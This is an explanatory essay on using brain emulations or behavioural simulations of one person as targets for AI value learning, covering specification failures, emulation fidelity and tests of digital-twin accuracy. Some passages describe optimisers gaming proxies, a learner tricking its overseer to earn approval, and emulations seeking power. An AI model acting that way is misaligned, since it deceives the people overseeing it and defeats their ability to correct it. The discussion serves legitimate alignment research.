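# Brain emulations and behavioural simulations of one person as value-learning targets

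## What does it mean to make one simulated person the target?

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that learn their goals from evidence about what people value, instead of being given goals that a programmer wrote in advance. The evidence can come from many people, but one family of proposals takes it from a simulation of a single person. The simulation might be a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. It might instead be a behavioural simulation, a model that predicts what someone would say or do from records of them, without copying their brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but behavioural simulations of real people exist, and papers on language models often call them digital twins.

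In either case, designers train or define an AI system to match some output of the simulation. That output is the target, and the original is the living person whose brain or records went into the simulation.

### Why not write the goal down?

These proposals grew out of pessimism about specifying a system's goal directly. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) describes a system whose goal is to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Making the system clever enough to work out what its designers meant doesn't help much, because it could understand their intention without acting on it. Humans, for example, use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

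Soares's main example is a suggestion that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later conceded was flawed. Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and posture, then having a much more capable system take whatever actions would produce the most recognised emotion. The capable system would score highest by making a vast number of tiny animatronic dolls, each just good enough to trigger the recogniser, rather than by making people happy. In ordinary life nearly everything that looks happy is about two metres tall and matters morally, so nobody thinks to include size or moral worth in the score. The score therefore counts only happy-looking objects, and it is highest when those objects are tiny and morally worthless.

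Soares takes the general form of the problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose $n$ variables describe the world and the goal depends on only $k$ of them, with $k < n$. An optimiser will give up any amount of the other $n-k$ for a small gain in the score, so it often drives them to extremes, and if people cared about one of them the result can be terrible. Patching the goal doesn't fix this, because each patch closes one route to a high count but the system still maximises the count. If designers insist on real humans, the system drugs those humans, and if designers forbid drugs, it stimulates the brain's pleasure centres directly. Designers also can't list all the routes beforehand. In an experiment by Bird and Layzell, an evolutionary algorithm whose task was to design an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a crude radio and amplified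 signals from nearby machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put it more bluntly, writing that explicitly coding a complete set of human goals "appears to be hopelessly out of reach" (quoted in Petersen, 2016, *Superintelligence as superethical*). Programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so a definition would ultimately have to be written in mathematical operators and memory addresses. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) notes that Davis attacked Bostrom's argument and Bensinger defended it. The point about programming languages is also weaker now that a language model can apply the word "happiness" about as well as most people do. The contraceptive point still holds because it doesn't depend on vocabulary.

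If people can't write the goal down, perhaps a machine can learn it. Soares compares this to recognising cats in video, where nobody can write the rule by hand but a trained recogniser works. But training data can mislead as badly as a written rule. He retells an old machine-learning parable in which a classifier seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden among trees but had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Examples of happy people labelled "good" and suffering people labelled "bad" could go wrong in the same way and bring back the problem of the dolls, because nobody would think to include a doll labelled "worthless". A careful system would notice what its examples leave open and ask the programmers. But it might spend its first week asking about irrelevant details, such as wind patterns, and the programmers might lose interest before it asked whether brains matter.

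A good enough model of a human being already contains the answer to that question, so Soares sketches another design. Designers mark one part of the system's world model as the model of its operator and write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it. The system then rates outcomes by those preferences. Making one simulated person the target is the extreme case of this design, using the most faithful model of one human that anyone can get.

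### Copying the mechanism and fitting the behaviour

How faithful, and faithful to what? Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew the distinction that most later writers use: a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them. They also give a stricter version. Describe the brain as

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

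where $x(t)$ is its state at time $t$, $I$ its input and $O$ its output. The rule $f$ carries one state into the next, and $g$ turns a state into behaviour. A second system, with rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$ once one relabels the states one for one. An impossibly large table listing a person's response to every possible history of inputs would pass the first test and fail the second.

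Even the first test is too hard if taken strictly. Brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, so any copy would eventually drift away from its original, however small the initial error. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard that requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that meets this standard does something the original might well have done, but not necessarily what the original would have done. This difference matters if the copy's decision is to be used as a target.

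For value learning, the two kinds of simulation differ in practice in situations that the records don't cover. An emulation processes a new situation with the same machinery the person would have used. A behavioural simulation has to extrapolate from old answers, and two models that fit those answers equally well can extrapolate differently. Sandberg and Bostrom count it as a convenience that, on their hypothesis, builders of an emulation would need only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its states change, not an understanding of how the whole brain works. For value learning this is a drawback, because the builders could run a person on a computer without knowing which parts of the program amount to her caring about anything.

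### Why a copy looks like a shortcut

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. On that view, intelligence doesn't bring decent values with it, so someone has to build them in. Bostrom also describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem about as unlike as two people can be, are close neighbours in it. A simulated person is an appealing target because a machine built as a copy of a human starts out inside this cluster.

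A digital mind made from a human template might inherit the template's motivations, and might keep some of them even after enhancement had made it far more intelligent. Bostrom calls this predictability through inheritance. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists inherited human motives as one of three supposed benefits of brain emulation, along with better-understood performance and a slower takeoff. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's notes on the book, covers the broader strategy, which Bostrom calls augmentation. It starts with a being whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more capable, instead of constructing motives from nothing.

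The argument is that a person's values depend on how her brain works, so a faithful copy, which works the same way, has the same values. Nobody has to state those values or have a theory of what values are. Not needing a theory is an attraction because Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complains that none of the value-learning proposals he surveys offers a satisfactory definition of values.

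The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the word "faithful". Bostrom warns that a mind's goals could easily become corrupted during uploading, or later during operation and enhancement. The argument is much weaker for behavioural simulations, since matching a person's recorded answers doesn't show that the simulation works the same way inside. A model that predicts a person's kindness need not be kind. At best it holds information about the person's values, and designers must still build another system to act on that information.

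Even if an emulation is perfect, it follows only that it contains the person's values. Someone still has to extract them to give another system a goal, and an ordinary case shows how much about that step remains undecided.

### Mara's dinner

Mara, a hypothetical person, votes for animal-welfare laws whenever she can, but she eats meat. When friends point this out, she sincerely says she means to stop. What should a household system order her for dinner if it has learned "Mara's values" from a simulation of her?

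One way to use the simulation is to let it deliberate. The simulated Mara gets a very long time to think, perhaps with a library and a lot of computing power, and the AI system takes her final conclusion as the definition of its goal. This is a form of indirect normativity, which means defining a goal as the output of some process instead of stating it. *Indirect decision theory* outlines the basic idea, defining the utility of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be after idealised reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, worked out a precise version but denied that it was an adequate solution. Getting the correct output from such a long reflection is very hard, because small infidelities can accumulate over years of simulated thought, and nobody can check the result against the original Mara, who has never thought for that long. The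 system orders lentils if Mara's reflection ends where her votes point, but she might instead reason her way out of caring about chickens, in which case it would not order them.

The simulation can also be used for imitation, where the system does whatever Mara would do in its place. The simulation then has to produce the correct action in every situation the system will meet, including rare ones, but it doesn't have to specify what is good. The simulated Mara orders the chicken on most evenings, so the system does too. It also copies her lapses. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation can at best match human performance. That limit will disappoint people who want a system to do better by Mara than she does herself, though it may reassure those who fear powerful optimisers.

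The remaining use of the simulated person is as a judge. Another system proposes actions, the simulation scores them, and the highest-scoring action is chosen. *Superintelligence 21*, from the same reading group, describes a similar proposal by Christiano, in which an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a similar division, in which a reward function is learned from a user's feedback and a separate policy is then trained to maximise it. That user is a living person, but a simulated one could supply the feedback.

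The simulation must judge unfamiliar options correctly, because a capable system searches widely and will find proposals that nobody ever put to Mara. If the simulation overrates a few of them by mistake, the search will tend to pick those. How the designers use the scores also matters. *Superintelligence 21* contrasts two systems whose owner calls some of their actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner trained to maximise that signal gains by tricking the owner into repeating the word. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable. Like the reinforcement learner, a system that simply maximises the simulated Mara's approval gains by tricking her.

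Suppose the system proposes cultivated meat, grown from cells without slaughter, and Mara has never considered it. Whether she ought to approve depends on why she votes as she does. If she objects to suffering, cultivated meat may be acceptable to her, but if she objects to treating animals as material, it may not be. Her votes are the same in both cases. Sotala gives a legal example of the same difficulty. American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court made the airways public, plausibly because this took away little of what landowners had wanted from ownership and made a new kind of travel possible. A record of preferences without reasons could not have supported that judgement. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a more hopeful view. It argues that human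 values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so a model could infer a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour.

None of this settles what Mara wants tonight. Sotala describes a test in which children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they will receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, but that doesn't mean they prefer fewer treats. Mara's dinners may likewise be a failure to do what she really wants. Sotala also cites the drug addict who wants the drug and wants not to want it, and evidence that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain. A less charitable reading is that Mara's dinners show what she values and her good intentions are only talk. Both accounts fit everything she has done so far, and both would fit a perfect copy of her, which would also vote for the laws, eat the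 chicken and promise to stop.

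## What would a brain emulation capture of a person's values?

No real emulation of Mara would be a perfect copy that votes, eats and makes promises just as she does. Its builders would rely on a long series of measurements and guesses, and a mistake in any of them could change what the copy cares about while leaving her vocabulary and memory for faces intact. How likely that is depends on which parts of the brain support a person's values, and on whether the builders measured those parts or guessed.

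### Where values might sit in a brain

Neuroscientists have no agreed account of what a brain emulation would capture of a person's values. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest, as one possibility, dividing human values into three layers. The bottom layer consists of emotional systems that humans share with all other mammals: play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. This list comes from affective neuroscience, which studies the brain basis of emotion across species. The middle layer contains human elaborations of these systems, such as family membership, gift giving and attachment to a group. The top layer is what several thousand years of argument and culture have made of the other two. Under this division, Mara's votes might combine an old mammalian capacity for care with arguments she heard from friends.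 Sarma and colleagues add that reproducibility problems are widespread in the underlying literature, so the details are unreliable.

The layers correspond very roughly to different physical things. What Mara has learned, including her convictions about animals, presumably depends largely on the strengths of her synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Her drives depend heavily on older structures beneath the cortex. The hypothalamus, for example, regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature and plays a part in sex, aggression and parental care. Cell groups in the brainstem supply much of the brain with neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole populations of cells respond. Hormones from the rest of the body act on all of these systems. Experience and argument can change what she wants only because of plasticity, the processes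 by which connections strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear.

### Copying a brain step by step

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual plan for emulating a brain. Researchers record the living brain's activity first, because mapping the brain destroys it. They then preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every cell from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers turn the resulting map into equations, run them as a program and connect the program to a robotic or simulated body.

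Fixing a brain stops its activity, so the copy would start without whatever mood Mara was in. This probably wouldn't change her values, since people come out of deep anaesthesia with the convictions they had before.

Tracing errors are more worrying. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, cite a reconstruction of a larval fruit fly's brain in which manual checks suggested that some connections were missing. They point out that such gaps could erase or distort a person's memories, since memories are thought to depend on connections. The same could happen to a value, and it would be harder to notice. Mara's friends will realise that something is wrong if her copy can't remember her wedding, but if the copy cares somewhat less about chickens, they may think she has changed her mind.

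Even a flawless wiring diagram made by electron microscopy shows which cells contact each other but very little about which transmitter passes between them, which receptors the receiving cell has or how easily it fires. Evidence from *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with about 300 neurons, suggests that these omissions matter. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues review, Randi and colleagues activated single neurons with light and watched how other cells in the worm's head responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

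In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Barry Bentley made the stronger claim that synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. Randi's experiment is better evidence, because two cells can be correlated when they share an input or communicate through a third cell. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, small messenger molecules that act over seconds to hours. Mammals use neuropeptides too, including in hunger, stress and social attachment, so a wiring diagram alone omits a kind of signalling that matters a great deal for motivation.

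Expansion microscopy could recover some of the molecular information that electron microscopy doesn't provide. Researchers swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve synapses, and they can keep molecular labels in the tissue.

Modellers then have to work out how each cell behaves. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, consider it impractical or impossible to measure the physiology of every cell and synapse in one brain. They expect modellers to measure samples of many cell types and use machine learning to infer the properties of the rest from how they look in the images. If the aim is to capture one person's values, this may be the most damaging step in the procedure. The emulation would preserve what is distinctive about Mara's wiring, but where her cells respond differently from other people's, it may give them something close to the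 average response for their type.

Linssen and Koene mention one such difference, a common variant of the COMT gene. The variant affects how the prefrontal cortex breaks down dopamine, and researchers have linked it to working memory. It would be easy to put back, because a laboratory can sequence Mara's genome. Properties that depend on what has happened to her would be much harder to recover.

Current models also leave out things their builders know about. Zanichelli and colleagues find that most omit neuromodulation. Their scale for rating models covers plasticity, from a completely static network to one whose connections grow and disappear, and, separately, whether a model learns over seconds, days or years. A static copy of Mara might give the right answer about tonight's dinner, but no argument could change its mind, so it would be useless for a proposal in which the simulated person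 reflects for a very long time.

### How much detail is enough?

Nobody knows what a brain emulation would capture of a person's values. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom considered eleven levels of detail for emulations, from coarse models of whole populations of neurons to individual molecules. Participants in their workshop thought three of the levels most plausible, according to AI Impacts (2015). The simplest of these, a spiking neural network, treats each neuron as a unit that fires when its input is strong enough. An electrophysiological model adds the ion channels and voltages within each cell, and a metabolome model adds the concentrations of chemicals. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at each level, and of the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much.

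| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year, if supercomputer trends held | Year, if commodity-computer trends held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | $10^{18}$ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | $10^{22}$ | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | $10^{25}$ | 2044 | 2087 |

The model in the bottom row needs ten million times as much computing as the one in the top row. That gap matters for values because a spiking model can include at most a crude approximation of the slow chemistry of motivation. If the approximation is good enough, emulating a person's values takes comparatively little computing. If it isn't, a spiking model might reproduce Mara's arithmetic and chess openings long before anyone has enough computing to run a model that reproduces her patience.

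These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The 2019 date was too early, but Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany have since shown that the supercomputer JUPITER can run a spiking network about the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory and the speed of connections between processors now limit large simulations more than processing speed does. They estimate that a single current graphics processor is fast enough to run a simple model of a mouse brain, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory and the model needs one to two terabytes.

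A bigcomputer doesn't help if researchers don't know what to simulate on it. Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, told *New Scientist* that people can simulate something the size of a brain but not the brain itself. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Warwick make the same point in a review, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They propose grading emulations by how much biological measurement constrains them, with less weight on the number of neurons.

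### The missing body

Even an accurate emulation of Mara's whole brain would be set up to receive signals from a body. An empty stomach releases hormones that act on the hypothalamus, a racing heart feeds back into fear, and sex and stress hormones shift what people want over hours or years. One objection to emulation is that values belong to a living body with needs, so a program made from the brain alone would lose or change some of them.

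Zanichelli and colleagues take at least part of this seriously. They plan to feed hormones and other bodily signals into the emulation, as well as light and sound, and they list whether the brain can be isolated from the body as an open question. Even the worm projects have had trouble simulating the link between the body and the nervous system. In OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven simulation of *C. elegans* that began in 2011, the simulated nervous system moves a simulated body, but as of 2018 the body sent no signals back.

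People with severe spinal injuries lose most sensation from the body, but they don't lose their politics or their love for their children as a result. This suggests that convictions can survive the loss of many bodily signals. It only partly answers the objection, because hormones still reach the brain through the blood. A simulated body could also supply rough versions of the missing signals, and those might be enough.

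An emulation may not capture a person's appetites, and this could mislead people about her values. Suppose Mara's emulation has no stomach and never gets hungry. Offered a choice of dinners, it picks lentils every time, in line with her votes. The conflict between her principles and her appetite would have disappeared because the builders left out a hormone, but a designer might conclude that this is the true Mara, freed from temptation. An emulation with a different omission might have lost the principles instead. Unless the builders know what they have left out, they can't tell whether a copy has resolved a conflict or was never able to feel it.

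### What researchers have built

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the state of wiring maps and recordings as of September 2025. The table below includes only what researchers have measured.

| Animal | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete brains | About half the nervous system |
| Fruit fly, adult | Whole brain in a female, whole central nervous system in a male | Tens of thousands |
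| Zebrafish larva | Whole brains imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny regions, in patients |

In the human sample, people had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Brain emulation aims to copy a particular individual, but neural recordings and wiring maps from the same individual are exceptionally rare in any species.

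John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986 after fifteen years' work. They assembled it from five animals (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male), so it was never the wiring of any one worm. Synapses differ even between genetically identical worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues think this may explain some of the differences in their behaviour. Sceptics ask why there is still no convincing digital worm decades later, a complaint acknowledged on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. They also point to Blue Brain, a rodent brain simulation project that started in 2005 and missed several of its original goals.

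Progress since then includes BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that combines neurons, a body and an environment, and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predict neural activity up to about twenty seconds ahead, but do not model what the worm senses or does. Whole-brain models of the adult fruit fly predict which neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Feeding is a motivated behaviour, so the fly models come closest to capturing something like a value. But predicting which cells trigger a feeding movement is far from predicting what a particular fly would give up for food.

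In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*). They took the biological details from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, so the result isn't a copy of any particular mouse. Other groups fit predictive models to recordings from the senses. Mineault and colleagues call these models sensory digital twins and value them mainly as a way to find out why animal perception is so robust. Such a model can show how a mouse sees without showing what it wants to look at.

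Almost all the mammalian milestones involve the cortex. The mapped cubic millimetres of mouse and human brain are both cortex, the million recorded neurons are in cortex, and the large simulations on Fugaku and JUPITER are of cortex. The hypothalamus and brainstem, on which hunger, fear, rage and care heavily depend, are largely absent. This focus makes sense for people who study vision or test supercomputers, but it means we can learn less from current progress about emulating a person's values than about emulating her perception.

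Forecasts and cost projections vary too widely for any of them to deserve much weight. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate from an earlier estimate that mapping a human brain by electron microscopy would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. In a 2023 talk at the Foresight workshop, Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome proposed that scanning a brain, including every synapse, was feasible within a year for less than $100 million. The larger figure also covers tracing and correction, but that doesn't come close to explaining a difference of more than a hundred thousand times.

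Current costs support the pessimists. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per reconstructed neuron at about $100 in recent zebrafish work, down from $16,500 for the original worm reconstruction. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, before allowing for human neurons being much larger.

The cost of mapping a brain could fall quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to seventeen years, and that correcting the tracing alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now projects that it could be done in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain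 simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

### Fitting a model to one person's recordings

Mineault and colleagues describe a cheaper approach, embodied digital twins, that doesn't require imaging the brain under a microscope. Researchers record a subject's brain activity and behaviour over a long period, train a model to predict what comes next from what came before, and then run the model in a virtual body. The training resembles that of a language model, with neural signals and movements in place of words. The result lies between an emulation and a behavioural simulation, because it reproduces measured brain activity but not necessarily the mechanism that generated it.

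The largest human project of this general kind has so far only been announced. On 2 November 2026 Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That averages 140 hours a person, which is an enormous amount for brain imaging. The scanners will measure blood flow and oxygenation at high resolution, along with the magnetic fields that neural activity produces. But Zanichelli and colleagues largely leave such methods out of their survey, because the methods can't resolve single neurons and so can't supply the detail an emulation needs.

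The plan also describes one model of "the human brain", trained on everybody's data. Fitting it to Mara would be a further step. Zhang and colleagues insist that a true digital twin must represent a specific living person and keep changing as that person changes. They expect builders to combine microscopic maps of limited regions, statistics about cell types and connections over larger areas, and MRI scans of the individual. At the Foresight workshop, Roman Bauer similarly proposed fine-tuning a standard blueprint brain for each person. Designs like these combine coarse data about Mara with fine detail from other people. If her concern for animals depends on fine detail, the model will tend to reproduce those people's concern for animals instead of hers.

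Brain recordings could in principle reveal more about Mara's values than her behaviour does. Her orders and promises are consistent with her being either weak-willed or insincere, and recordings might show whether she struggles when she orders the chicken. According to Mineault and colleagues, the safety case for these models rests partly on the assumption that brain data constrain a model more strongly than behaviour alone. They say such assumptions are hard to evaluate.

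Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on someone's diary to illustrate the difference between having the mechanism and having the output. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A model fitted to scans has far more information than one trained on a diary, but it too has to extrapolate when Mara faces something that never came up in the scanner. Text-based simulations have at least one advantage over the scan-based model, because researchers have already measured how accurate they are for particular people.

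### How would anyone test it?

Linssen and Koene define an emulation's fidelity as how closely its characteristics match those of the original person. They propose comparing the two on a large battery of neural and behavioural tests. The emulation should match the original's scores, even the low ones, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic. By the same standard, an emulation of a spiteful person should be spiteful.

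Most of the behavioural tests that Linssen and Koene discuss measure skills. Subjects find their way through mazes, recall a letter shown several steps earlier, or name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Other tests cover personal memories, social cognition and helpful behaviour, which come closer to values. Linssen and Koene stress that no canonical battery of tests exists and that passing even a comprehensive one would be necessary but not sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues include "personality-defining characteristics" on their rating scale but say they don't address whether an emulation preserves personality. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the timing of emulation, mentions that emulations could serve as "ground-truth" for human values but doesn't pursue the question.

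A test of whether an emulation has Mara's values would have to begin before the scan, because slicing her brain kills her and nobody can question her afterwards. She would need to answer many of the questions more than once, so that the testers know how consistent her answers are. They should also watch what she does when something is at stake, since what she eats for dinner already differs from what she promises. She would have to make unfamiliar choices while hungry, angry or frightened, because a copy with faulty drives might match her perfectly when she is calm. The testers would then put the emulation in the same situations, which raises an ethical problem if emulations have moral status.

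Comparing single decisions can't show whether a copy of Mara is good, since even a good copy will sometimes choose differently from her. Mineault and colleagues compare this to climate modelling, where a model that can't predict the weather a month ahead may still get the climate right. They favour an "embodied Turing test", in which a judge watches a virtual animal in many environments. A virtual beaver passes if it does the sorts of things that beavers do, even if the real one would have done something different next.

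The test for one person's values has to be much stricter than that. A virtual human who behaves as humans generally do would pass the beaver's test but might share none of Mara's commitments. The testers need choices that Mara would make differently from people who resemble her, such as a sister who grew up in the same house. If the sister would also pass, the test hasn't shown that the emulation kept anything specific to Mara.

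It is also hard to decide when to test an emulation. Linssen and Koene expect uploading to change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals, because she will have left her biological body behind. They suggest running the first battery of tests immediately afterwards, before her new circumstances can change her. That would detect damage from the copying, but it would miss a faulty plasticity rule that slowly changes her values over months. Later tests could detect the change, but by then nobody could say with confidence whether the rule caused it or whether Mara herself would have changed the same way in such a strange situation.

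### Would a faithful copy be safe?

The Foresight workshop's organisers described emulation as a way to get software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Bostrom was more cautious about the three possible benefits he listed: better-understood performance, inherited human motives, and a slower takeoff from human-level ability to something far beyond it.

People have long experience of human minds, but only of complete ones with bodies, running at normal speed. That experience is a limited guide to a mind that never gets hungry or that thinks a thousand times faster than anyone it talks to. The slower takeoff has the most obvious difficulty today, since it helps only if emulation arrives before other powerful AI. *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how its author first hoped emulation would reduce the risks from AI but is now less certain, given the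 speed of AI development. Some people also worry that the neuroscience needed for emulation would speed up other AI without making it safer, though the workshop's organisers report no consensus on this.

The advantage of emulation that bears on values is that it inherits a person's motives, but the standard reply is that a faithful copy inherits all of them, including rage, which is on the same mammalian list as care. Mineault and colleagues accept that naively replicating a human brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths, and they don't think choosing an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would eliminate the problem. There is also no reason to expect copying to remove the desire for power. An emulation that could duplicate itself would have opportunities that its original never had, and Mara's blameless record as a private citizen is weak evidence about what her emulation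 would do with them.

This is most serious if the emulation acts in the world. An emulation that another system only consults as a judge has less power to abuse, but a vindictive one will still give vindictive scores, and the system that learns from those scores may have plenty of power.

Mineault and colleagues recommend copying selectively, keeping capacities such as cooperation and leaving out known flaws. They consider this most straightforward for models of what the brain computes, and speculative for detailed emulations. Selective copying also gives up much of emulation's appeal, because copying a whole brain was supposed to work without knowing how it produces a person's values. To remove Mara's rage without changing her indignation at how farms treat chickens, the editors would have to know how the two differ in her brain.

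## How well do behavioural simulations predict a particular person?

Researchers can already test behavioural simulations against the people being simulated, which they can't yet do with brain emulations. They ask someone many questions, withhold some of her answers from the simulation, and count how many of those it predicts correctly. They have done this with about three thousand Americans since 2024, and how impressive the results look depends heavily on what they are compared with.

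### Building a simulation from an interview

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test. The November 2026 revision uses a much newer language model. The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults, using quotas so that the group roughly matched the population in age, race, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions and added about 80 follow-ups. The script came from an existing study of American lives and was not written to help with the later tests. It starts with the participant's life story and goes on to work, health, money, politics and religion. The final question, for which the script allows 80 seconds, is "What do you value the most in your life?"

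Participants then completed the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's responses were.

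Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They put information about one participant into the prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and asked it up to four survey questions at a time. They compared five kinds of input: basic demographics, a paragraph the participant wrote about herself, her survey answers, her interview transcript, and the survey answers and transcript together. At list prices, the combined version cost $1.91 per participant for 244 answers, so a designer could afford to consult a simulated person often.

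The simulation's input must not include the answers it has to predict. When the input included survey answers, the researchers removed the question they were asking, and for personality they removed every question about the same trait. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that duplicated something else in the study, such as whether the participant's mother had worked, leaving 150. Related questions stayed in, so a simulation predicting someone's view of sex before marriage could use her answer about sex between young teenagers. The transcripts contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. On the rest, the model presumably had to rely on what similar people tend to say.

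| Input | GSS answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Personality profile (correlation) | Economic games (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 77% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 76% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 88% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 92% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
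| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the result. Three of them founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, after the data had been collected and first analysed, but before the paper was revised. Outside researchers can apply for access to the survey answers and the simulations' responses, but not to the interviews.

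### What a score of 92% means

Normalised accuracy divides the simulation's score by the participants' own retest agreement:

$$\frac{72.8}{79.5} \approx 0.92$$

It is tempting to read this as saying that the simulation is 92% of the way to being the person. But consider a predictor that knows nothing about anybody and always gives the most common answer in the sample. It is right 59.3% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is

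$$\frac{59.3}{79.5} \approx 0.75.$$

Even random guessing gets 44%. A score of 75% therefore requires no knowledge of the individual at all, and the useful figure is how much of the distance between the common answer and the person's own retest the simulation covers:

$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} = \frac{13.5}{20.2} \approx 0.67$$

That is still a good result. By the same calculation, the interview alone covers about half of the distance, and the demographic simulation about 5%. Using a person's age, gender, race, ideology and party barely improved the model's predictions over choosing the most common answer, while using her own words and answers improved them a lot.

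Retest agreement is a benchmark for these scores, but not a strict ceiling. Suppose Mara answers the same yes-or-no question twice, saying yes with probability 0.9 each time, independently. Her two answers agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A predictor that always says yes is right 90% of the time, which is higher than her retest agreement. If every question had two options and everyone wavered equally, retest agreement of 79.5% would imply a best possible score of about 88%.

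On the other hand, participants may remember their answers from two weeks earlier and repeat them, which raises their agreement without making their opinions any firmer. Park and colleagues compared their two-week correlations with reliability estimates from older GSS panels, whose waves were two years apart. The two-week correlations were higher for 108 of the 131 questions that both studies covered, averaging 0.81 against 0.73. They conclude that the retest is a demanding standard for a simulation, which is fair, but a score of 100% would not show that a simulation is indistinguishable from its original.

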